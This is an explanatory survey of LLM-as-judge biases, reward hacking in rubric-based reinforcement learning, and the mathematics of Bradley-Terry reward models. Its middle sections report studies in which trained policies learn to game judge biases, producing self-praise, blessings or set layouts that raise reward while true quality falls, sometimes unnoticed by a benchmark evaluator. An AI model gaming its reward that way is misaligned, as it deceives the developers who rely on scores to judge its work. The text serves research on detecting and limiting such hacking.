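These judges are models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may differ. The preference for length isn't universal, since Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter response. When the longer answer was better because the shorter one was cut off, all five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

Whether a preference for length or formatting is a bias depends on what people want. Human raters also like longer responses. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of speech models, puts the length effect at 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people, so people share most of the judges' preference. The gap seems larger for formatting. On 30 of Soumik's pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

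One way to correct for length is to make the responses equally long. Asking for a word count isn't enough, because only 7% of one model's first drafts came within 10% of the target. Zarei and colleagues therefore had software count the words and send each summary back for rewriting until it fit. The longer summary then won 57% of decided comparisons, with an average length difference of about one word. The position bias reported above remained after this correction. Rewriting can change a summary's content, and a policy whose responses must all be the same length can't learn when a question needs a long answer.

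The other common correction is to estimate statistically how much length and formatting affect the judge's choices and subtract that effect from each model's win rate, as some public benchmarks do. This works on a finished set of comparisons, but training needs an accurate reward for each response as it arrives. A flat penalty for length would punish useful detail as well as padding. Removing the markup before judging is simple, but it hides tables and lists that help the reader.

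Soumik also combined several corrections by showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders, giving it a general rubric and asking it to reason step by step. Agreement with human votes rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance. The best combination agreed with human votes only 71% of the time.

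### Self-preference

A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. To tell which, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" judgment of the response from the judge's own score. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compares different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each model ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. If the other seven models place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the self-preference is two positions.

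All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions. Removing the scoring criteria didn't eliminate this bias, and telling the judges who had written each answer reduced it by only 0.09 positions. The bias was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the self-preference measured in earlier studies came from judges guessing. A judge that got a question wrong is often unsure which answer is better, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by chance. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and asked the judge again. On one set of open-ended requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of being better, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave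 other models' inferior answers. Across the experiments they repeated, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

That doesn't invalidate the medical result. Guesswork would pull a judge's ranking of its own answer towards the middle of the list, which would make the strongest models look biased against themselves, and none did. However, Ansari and colleagues can't separate favouritism from taste, because a model that prefers thorough answers will write thorough answers and also rank them highly, whoever wrote them.

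In GRPO training, all the responses in a group come from the same policy. If a judge gives a fixed bonus to models related to it, every score in the group rises equally, and the bonus disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. A judge's preference for certain kinds of text doesn't cancel, because some responses in the group fit that preference better than others. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier evidence of such a preference, in which judges gave higher scores than people did to text the judges found predictable.

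The usual advice is to choose a judge from another developer or to use a panel. Choosing a different model from the same developer may not be enough, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes evidence that judges also favour models from their own family. A panel averages out preferences that only one family has, but not those that nearly all judges share, such as the apparent preference for markdown.

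### Why training magnifies a bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $r_{\text{true}}$ is its true quality, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases on that response, and $\varepsilon$ is random error.

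When a developer uses the judge to compare two finished models, the random errors average out over many prompts, and the bias shifts the result only by the difference between the models' average $B$. If both models write at similar length and in a similar style, that difference is small and the better model still wins.

Training makes high-scoring responses more probable, whether the score comes from $r_{\text{true}}$ or from $B$. Random errors push the policy in different directions on different prompts and largely cancel, which may be why Lee and colleagues got a decent policy even from their weaker judge. A bias doesn't cancel, because it pushes the policy in the same direction on every prompt. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as the stage when the average $B$ keeps rising while average true quality stays flat or falls.

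For example, four responses in a GRPO group deserve scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, but the judge adds 0.5 to the last one for an irrelevant feature. Its score of 0.9 is now the only one above the group mean of 0.625, so GRPO makes the worst response more probable and the other three, including the best, less probable. The bonus would have no effect if all four responses had the feature or none did, so a policy can learn to exploit a bias only if the feature appears in some of its responses and not in others.

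*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's inconsistent verdicts often matter little for ranking models, because they occur mostly on pairs of responses that are nearly equal in quality. They are a much greater concern in training, where the responses come from one policy and most pairs are close.

### A bias added on purpose

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows a response's true quality or all of the judge's biases, so Wang and colleagues added a known bias themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with GRPO and rubrics. One judge scored each response normally, giving a "clean" reward. A second judge checked for one chosen feature, and the training reward was the clean reward plus 0.5 if the feature was present. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a particular layout. They tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and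 on health questions, for eight runs in all.

They dated the onset of hacking to the step at which the training reward had pulled away from the clean reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They calculated this step with 12 versions of the thresholds and took the most frequent result. They also calculated an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones and below 1 if it was less common.

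| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instruction following | Blessings | | no hacking |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
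| Health | Layout | | no hacking |

Within each task, hacking began earlier when good responses tended to have the feature. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for real quality then also makes the feature more common, until the policy produces it often enough for the bonus to become the main influence on training. The order stayed the same when they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0. However, each task had only three runs, and the pattern isn't perfect across tasks. In the two runs without hacking, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to find by chance. Wang and colleagues expect that longer training might have led to hacking in those runs too.

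Once hacking began, it usually spread fast, except with the layout, which the small model could not produce reliably. When asked directly for this layout, the model produced it correctly 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable policy might not have had this problem.

The hacked policies did worse on the skill they were meant to learn. For policies trained on instruction following, the table shows scores on IFBench, which tests that skill. For the others, it shows scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

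| Training reward | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean judge | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Clean judge plus bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Clean judge plus bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Clean judge plus bonus for layout | 27.3 | |
| Clean judge plus bonus for blessings | | 43.2 |

All three hacked instruction-following policies ended up worse than the starting model. On health, two of the three kept part of the gain. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares responses, did not show some of the damage. The self-praising instruction-following policy scored 10.5 on it, against 10.3 for the starting model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator favored the same features the policy had learned to produce. If so, a developer who relied on that benchmark would have missed the problem.

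The added bias was cruder than a natural one because the bonus was 0.5, half the range of the clean score, and was applied either in full or not at all. The experiment shows how hacking develops once a judge has a strong bias, but it doesn't measure how strong the biases of ordinary judges are.

### Weak and strong judges in real training

Mahmoud and colleagues studied judges' natural faults, without adding any. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using rubrics scored by a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in one run and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) in another. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, graded responses to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong judge agreed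 on 92% in both.

At each check, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and asked what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no trend | 19% to 28%, no trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the policy's apparent progress was false. The true share is probably higher, since a credit counted as false only if the panel was unanimous. The false share rose in the same way for policies two and four times larger. Part of the rise may come from the judge's ordinary mistakes, which make up more of the remaining apparent progress as real improvements run out. But quality also fell on HealthBench, where the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked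 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

In medicine, the two judges' agreement with the panel differed by only nine percentage points before training. By the end of training, the share of false new credits was about three times as high with the weak judge as with the other. Judges that differ modestly in accuracy on a fixed set of responses can therefore differ much more once a policy trains against them.

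The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They passed criteria that the response met only in part (36% of mistakes), credited claims that the response implied but never made (35%), or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion required (29%). The judges passed partly met criteria even though the grading instructions prohibited it, so better instructions alone seem unlikely to fix the problem.

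A better judge also can't penalise what the rubric leaves out. The medical policy described earlier was trained with the strong judge, yet the panel preferred it only when using the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the panel's marks without the rubric rose by 1.07 for completeness, but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The panel may have biases too, but if it has the common preference for longer responses, that would have helped the trained policy, which wrote much more.

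With the strong judge, overall quality fell less than half as much as with the weak judge in medicine, and about a fifth as much in science. But training on a narrow rubric still made the model worse. Even in science, the trained policy beat the untrained one in only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

### Stopping in time

Quality tends to rise before it falls, as it also does with scalar reward models, so a developer can limit the damage by stopping training at the peak. The training reward can't be used to find the peak because it keeps rising. Developers would be able to find it with a panel of frontier models, but many projects can't afford one.

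Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes fewer resources and needs no outside judge. They include the rubric in the policy's prompt, have the policy write responses, and then measure how much less probable those responses are when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training. In all four runs, it reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The gap can't be used to detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric.

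Wang and colleagues instead had an AI agent, without access to the clean scores, read the training logs and compare early responses with later ones. The agent placed the onset of hacking to within 16 steps in five of the six hacked runs and was 82 steps late in the other. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs.

### Rubric dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make the reward harder to exploit by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step before calculating the reward. All responses in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge marks the full list anyway, so the method needs no extra compute.

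To see why this might help, write a response's advantage over its group as $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the response's verdict on it minus the group's average. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the advantage has

$$\text{mean } (1-f)\,u \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{variance } f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

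The variance matters, but the smaller mean doesn't, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. An advantage of 6 that comes from a single criterion has a sum of squares of 36, while the same advantage spread evenly over six criteria has a sum of squares of 6. Dropout therefore makes the training signal noisiest for responses that do well on one criterion and no better than the rest on the others, which is how responses that rely on a simple trick tend to score. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

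They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to check the results on separate benchmarks. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

| Task | Dropout | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
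| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science policy lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its best checkpoint would have given a score of 67.5, far better than letting the dropout run continue, so dropout is useful mainly when a developer can't tell where the peak is. Removing groups of similar criteria together worked somewhat better than removing criteria one by one, because a near-duplicate of a removed criterion can keep rewarding the same trick. Removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower average than removing none, as did a rival method that gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

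Dropout also can't add a criterion that nobody wrote.

### Testing and repairing the rubric

Language models now write many of the rubrics used in training, and these rubrics can be wrong as well as incomplete. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested such rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the supplied documents reported no prevention trials. A generated rubric gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, treating the lack of trials as proof that the drug never works. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

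For each of 150 such questions, a model wrote an answer aimed at a high rubric score. An answer counted as a failure when it scored at least as well as an honest one and a separate checking model found that it went beyond what the evidence supported. Failure rates ranged from 8% for rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 of the hardest questions, rubrics written from a careful statement of what the evidence did and didn't support never failed. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithfulness to the evidence helped somewhat, but three leading models still failed on 22% to 49% of the hard questions.

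The exact rates are not very reliable. When Qin and colleagues changed only the checking model and kept the same rubrics, answers and scores, the failure rate rose from 33% to 76%. The questions are also deliberately unusual, so the rates don't measure how often rubrics for ordinary requests fail.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for such faults before training begins. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw, a second confirms the flaw, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats up to seven times. On nine test sets with a known better response, the repaired rubrics led to the right choice 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. The rubrics hardly grew in length. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described what might go wrong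 instead of writing out the flawed response.

They then trained three policies on rubrics from each method. Repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that adjust for length or style, so longer and more heavily formatted answers don't explain the gain. The size of the gain varied a lot. On one length-adjusted measure, the smallest policy won 15.6% of comparisons before training, 18.2% after training on rubrics written in one go and 24.3% after training on repaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, the figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%.

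Repairing a rubric takes many model calls, but this is done only once, before training starts. It is the only remedy tested so far that can add a missing criterion. It depends on a language model to detect the flaw, so any flaw that the models fail to detect will stay in the rubric.

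## Bradley-Terry reward models

A reward model learns from comparisons which responses deserve high scores, whereas a prompted judge follows written criteria. Each comparison records only which response won, so fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how scores lead to verdicts, usually the Bradley-Terry model.

### The formula

The model gives each response $a$ to a prompt $x$ a positive strength $s(x,a)$. The probability that $a$ beats $b$ is its share of their combined strength:

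$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{s(x,a)}{s(x,a) + s(x,b)}$$

A response with strength 7 beats one with strength 3 in 70% of comparisons. A neural network can output any number, positive or negative, so it's easier to work with the logarithm of the strength, $r(x,a) = \log s(x,a)$. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by $s(x,a)$ gives the second form:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

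The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, 0.85 gives 70%, and 2.94 gives 95%. The policy later receives the score $r(x,a)$ as its reward.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the formula in the 1920s to rate tournament players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). In 1959, Duncan Luce gave it a basis in the psychology of choice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces its use in RLHF to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which justified it by Luce's work. Later projects, including InstructGPT in 2022, applied it directly to language models.

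### Deriving it from noisy perception

Suppose each response has a fixed score, but a rater perceives it with some error. The rater perceives the quality of $a$ as $r(x,a) + \varepsilon_a$ and that of $b$ as $r(x,b) + \varepsilon_b$, and picks whichever seems better. The Bradley-Terry model follows if the errors are independent and have the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which $P(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$.

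Write $\Delta$ for the score difference $r(x,a) - r(x,b)$. Response $a$ wins when $\varepsilon_b < \varepsilon_a + \Delta$. If $\varepsilon_a$ happens to equal $t$, the probability of this is $\exp(-e^{-(t+\Delta)})$. Averaging over $t$, whose density is $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$, and substituting $z = e^{-t}$ gives

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \exp\!\big(-e^{-(t+\Delta)}\big)\, e^{-t} \exp\!\big(-e^{-t}\big)\, dt = \int_0^\infty e^{-z(1+e^{-\Delta})}\, dz = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

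If the errors are normally distributed instead, the result is a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, which uses the cumulative normal curve in place of $\sigma$. Nothing known about raters gives a reason to assume Gumbel errors in particular. Sun and colleagues cite better empirical fit and mathematical convenience as the reasons for preferring the logistic curve.

The error can come from one rater's wavering or from differences between raters, and the formula is the same in both cases. In Sun and colleagues' version, every rater has a fixed bias for or against each response and always gives the same verdict on a given pair, so the randomness comes from which rater the developer asks.

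### Likelihood, loss and gradient

A dataset holds $n$ comparisons. In comparison $i$, the rater saw prompt $x_i$, chose $a_i^+$ and rejected $a_i^-$. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual verdicts:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,a_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,a_i^-)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters. Maximum likelihood chooses the $\theta$ that makes this product largest. In practice, software minimises the average negative logarithm, which has its minimum at the same $\theta$:

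$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,a_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,a_i^-)\big)$$

The training loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities the model gives to the recorded verdicts. A verdict given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one given 0.1 adds 2.30. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes minimizing this loss as logistic regression on score differences.

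For a single pair with score difference $d = r_\theta(x,a^+) - r_\theta(x,a^-)$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = -\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,a^+) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,a^-)\big]$$

A training step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The size of the push depends on the factor $1 - \sigma(d)$, which is the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome and never reaches zero. If the model gave the verdict a probability of 90%, the factor is 0.1, and if it gave it 20%, the factor is 0.8.

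The size of the update also depends on the bracket, which *When Distance Distracts* (2025) points out is larger when the two responses are farther apart in the network's internal representation. If a correct and an incorrect solution use nearly the same words, the two terms in the bracket almost cancel, and the model learns little from the pair even when it ranks them wrongly. A pair that differs in style and subject produces a larger update for the same error.

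This loss uses only the direction of each preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to use its strength, graded from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"). One subtracts the grade from the score difference, so the chosen response needs a larger lead for the same loss when the preference is stronger. The other multiplies the pair's loss by the grade, as if the pair appeared that many times. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, accuracy was 91.5% with or without the subtraction and 92.7% with the multiplication. Meta used the subtraction for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because, as Lambert reports, the benefit had shrunk.

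### From a language model to a score

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Such a model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for each one. Its last layer turns the hidden state into a value for every possible next token. Developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number:

$$r_\theta(x,a) = w \cdot h(x,a)$$

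Here $h(x,a)$ is the hidden state at the last token of the response, and $w$ is a list of learned weights. By the last token, the network has processed the whole prompt and response. Training adjusts $w$ and usually the rest of the network. For each comparison, the same network scores both responses separately, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert says developers commonly train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

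Training a reward model differs from rating chess players because the same network scores every response. In the classical model, each competitor has a separate score, which takes many matches to estimate. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, fits the classical model well. Sun and colleagues count 130 competitors and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per competitor. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. A separate score for each response would be almost meaningless, and it couldn't be used to score the new responses that the policy writes during training. The network has to compute its scores from features of the text, so training on a comparison between two letters of condolence also changes the scores of other letters.

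### A worked example

Suppose three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, can each have any score, ignoring the network for now. A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, and B beats C in 7 of 10. A 70% win probability corresponds to a score difference of $\log(7/3) = 0.85$, so with C at 0, the best fit puts B at 0.85 and A at 1.69. The model then predicts that A beats C with probability $\sigma(1.69) = 84\%$, although nobody has compared them.

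Now suppose that raters do compare A with C ten times, and the verdicts split 5 to 5. The best fit to all 30 comparisons has scores of 0.54, 0.27 and 0:

| Pair | Observed | Best fit before the A–C comparisons | Best fit to all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 70% | 57% |
| B beats C | 70% | 70% | 57% |
| A beats C | 50% | 84% (prediction) | 63% |

The final fit matches none of the observed percentages, but it matches each response's total wins. The gradient is zero at the best fit, so the predicted number of wins equals the actual number for any response with its own free score. A won 12 of its 20 comparisons, or 60%, and its predicted win rates of 57% and 63% also average 60%. In the same way, B comes out at 50% and C at 40%.

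In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove the general result that if each response can have any score and the data cover all pairs evenly, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule.

With only ten comparisons per pair, a misfit this large would occur by chance about one time in seven even if the model were correct. With a thousand comparisons per pair and the same percentages, the model would clearly be wrong.

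### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a precise answer. With unlimited data, the loss equals a constant plus an average divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = C + \mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( \mathrm{Ber}(p) \,\big\|\, \mathrm{Ber}(\hat{p}_\theta) \big) \Big]$$

Here $p$ is the true preference probability for a pair, $\hat{p}_\theta$ is the model's estimate, and the average weights each pair by how often it appears in the dataset. The best fit is the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence from the true probabilities. If some set of scores reproduces every $p$, the best fit does too.

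The result therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected. If the worked example had 1,000 comparisons between A and C instead of ten, still evenly split, the best fit would give A only a 50.1% chance of beating B, even though A won seven of the ten comparisons with B.

More data doesn't eliminate the error that arises when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that follow the model, then altered the probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. They trained small networks on up to 131,072 comparisons. With more data, the learned scores approached the best-fitting ones in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they didn't.

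### What comparisons can't determine

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so the model's predictions stay the same. For example, scores of 1.69, 0.85 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 101.69, 100.85 and 100. Ordinary datasets compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. The network's scores for a prompt still have some overall level, but these comparisons can't be used to check whether that level is right.

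The constant specific to each prompt is harmless in policy training. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, best-of-$n$ selection compares responses to one prompt, and the constant adds the same amount to the training objective for every policy. But it matters when a developer compares scores across prompts. A rule such as "keep every response that scores above 2" may mostly select responses to prompts with high constants.

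A chain of comparisons must also connect two responses before their scores can be compared. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the pairs, you can add any number to both C's and D's scores without changing the fit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that scores are finite only if, however you divide the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. For example, a response that has never lost has no finite best-fitting score.

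When a network computes the scores, links between texts can come from shared features as well as from shared comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of connectivity for this case. It is low when two reward models could agree closely on the pairs in the training data and still disagree about the responses that matter later. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, keeping the language model fixed and fitting only the last layer, and tested all four on the same UltraFeedback pairs:

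| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dialogue data) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP (posts from Reddit) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Low connectivity was associated with low accuracy, even where the score gaps were large. But four datasets are too few to establish much, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test.

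Comparing responses to different prompts would fix the prompts' constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues found that, with simulated raters, these comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt pairs did, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the simulated raters made fewer mistakes. But these raters were reward models, which can score any response, while a person would have no obvious way to judge whether a letter of condolence is better than a recipe.

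### One number per response

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model and says that real preferences often violate them. The most basic assumption is that a single score can represent a response. Sixteen responses have 120 pairwise preference probabilities, and the model derives them all from 15 numbers, since one of the 16 scores can be set arbitrarily. Under this assumption, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The 70%, 70% and 50% in the worked example break this rule.

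Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model because responses have several qualities, and raters notice different ones in different pairs. Two accurate responses might differ mainly in tone, while a third stands out for a factual error. In the extreme case, the preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can represent.

PPO and GRPO need one number per response, so a model with richer output than a single score would have to reduce it to a number before training could use it. Restricting the model to one score per response also lets it learn from few comparisons. Fang and colleagues add that, among all sets of preference probabilities that match a given average win rate for each response, the Bradley-Terry set has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds the least extra structure. Bradley-Terry is therefore a sensible default when you trust only the average win rates, but this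 doesn't guarantee that its predictions for individual pairs are correct.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that a Bradley-Terry score shows which of two responses is better but not whether either is good enough to use. It proposes having the language model give a probability to each mark on a fixed scale. The preference probability is then the chance that a mark drawn for one response exceeds a mark drawn for the other. If raters either love or hate a response, its probabilities can have two peaks, which a single score can't show. A 32-billion-parameter model of this kind averaged 68.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 64.3% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. The two started from different language models, so the gain may not come from the method.

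### Only the difference matters

The model also assumes that a score difference of 0.85 always gives the higher-scoring response a 70% chance of being preferred, however good or similar the two responses are. This follows from the derivation, which assumes that each response has an independent error drawn from the same distribution.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores, which fails for near-copies. Suppose a developer corrects one wrong date in a response and shows raters both versions. Most of the text is identical, so the raters' errors about it cancel, and perhaps 95% choose the corrected version. If the original wins half its comparisons against an unrelated response, the model predicts that the corrected version will beat that response 95% of the time. In reality, correcting one date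 would hardly change the win rate against the unrelated response.

Pukdee and colleagues provide a test for such cases. If a developer draws each winner from one pool of responses to the prompt and, independently, each loser from another, the preferences always fit the Bradley-Terry model. A response's score is then the logarithm of its probability in the winners' pool divided by its probability in the losers' pool. A developer who writes each winner by editing the loser makes the two draws dependent, so the model may not fit. The test is easier to apply to the way a dataset was made than to the finished data, because checking for independence between long texts is difficult.

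The exact shape of the logistic curve matters less. Any increasing curve that is symmetric about 50% would give the better response the higher chance of winning. But a different curve wouldn't help with near-copies, because it would still assign the same probability to every pair with the same score difference.

### Pooling the raters

Under Sun and colleagues' reading, pooling all raters' verdicts is fine if each rater's biases are unrelated from one response to the next. But a rater who dislikes long answers dislikes all of them, and a population of such raters doesn't produce Bradley-Terry probabilities.

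*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that, when raters differ, the fitted scores again follow the average win rate. This can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Preferred by | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

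When all pairs are compared equally often, B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters rank A first. This is arguably the right result, since the other 40% rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues describe this kind of win as broad acceptability, and note the usual criticism that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

B's win is harder to defend because it depends on C. Without C in the data, A would win, since 60% of raters prefer it to B. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and each extra copy of C makes B look stronger. The scores therefore reflect how the developer sampled responses as well as what raters want. Replacing each pair's verdicts with the majority vote, as many projects do, also makes A the winner, because A beats both B and C.

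In theory, a reward model should give a score difference near zero to a pair that splits raters evenly, but real models don't always do so. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models gave contested pairs score differences similar to those of pairs on which raters agreed, even after training on every rater's individual label. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues removed much of the disagreement before training by filtering the verdicts as in HelpSteer3-Preference and then dropping pairs whose remaining verdicts averaged to no preference. This raised agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, from 0.489 to 0.878, but it also meant that the reward model wasn't trained on the pairs that divided people most.

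If raters differ only in care, there is a simple fix. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes variants that give each rater $u$ a reliability $\gamma_u$:

$$P(u \text{ prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \sigma\big(\gamma_u\,(r(x,a) - r(x,b))\big)$$

A rater with $\gamma_u = 0$ picks either response with equal probability, so that rater's verdicts don't affect the fitted scores. All raters still share one set of scores, so the model can account for careless raters but not for differences in what raters prefer.

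To account for differences in taste, a mixture model assumes several groups of raters, each with its own scores. These groups are hard to recover from anonymous comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise verdicts aren't enough and that raters must rank at least three responses. Fang and colleagues report an exception for two groups, which can almost always be recovered if the data cover every pair among at least five responses, but preference datasets fall far short of that coverage.

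### Treating comparisons as independent

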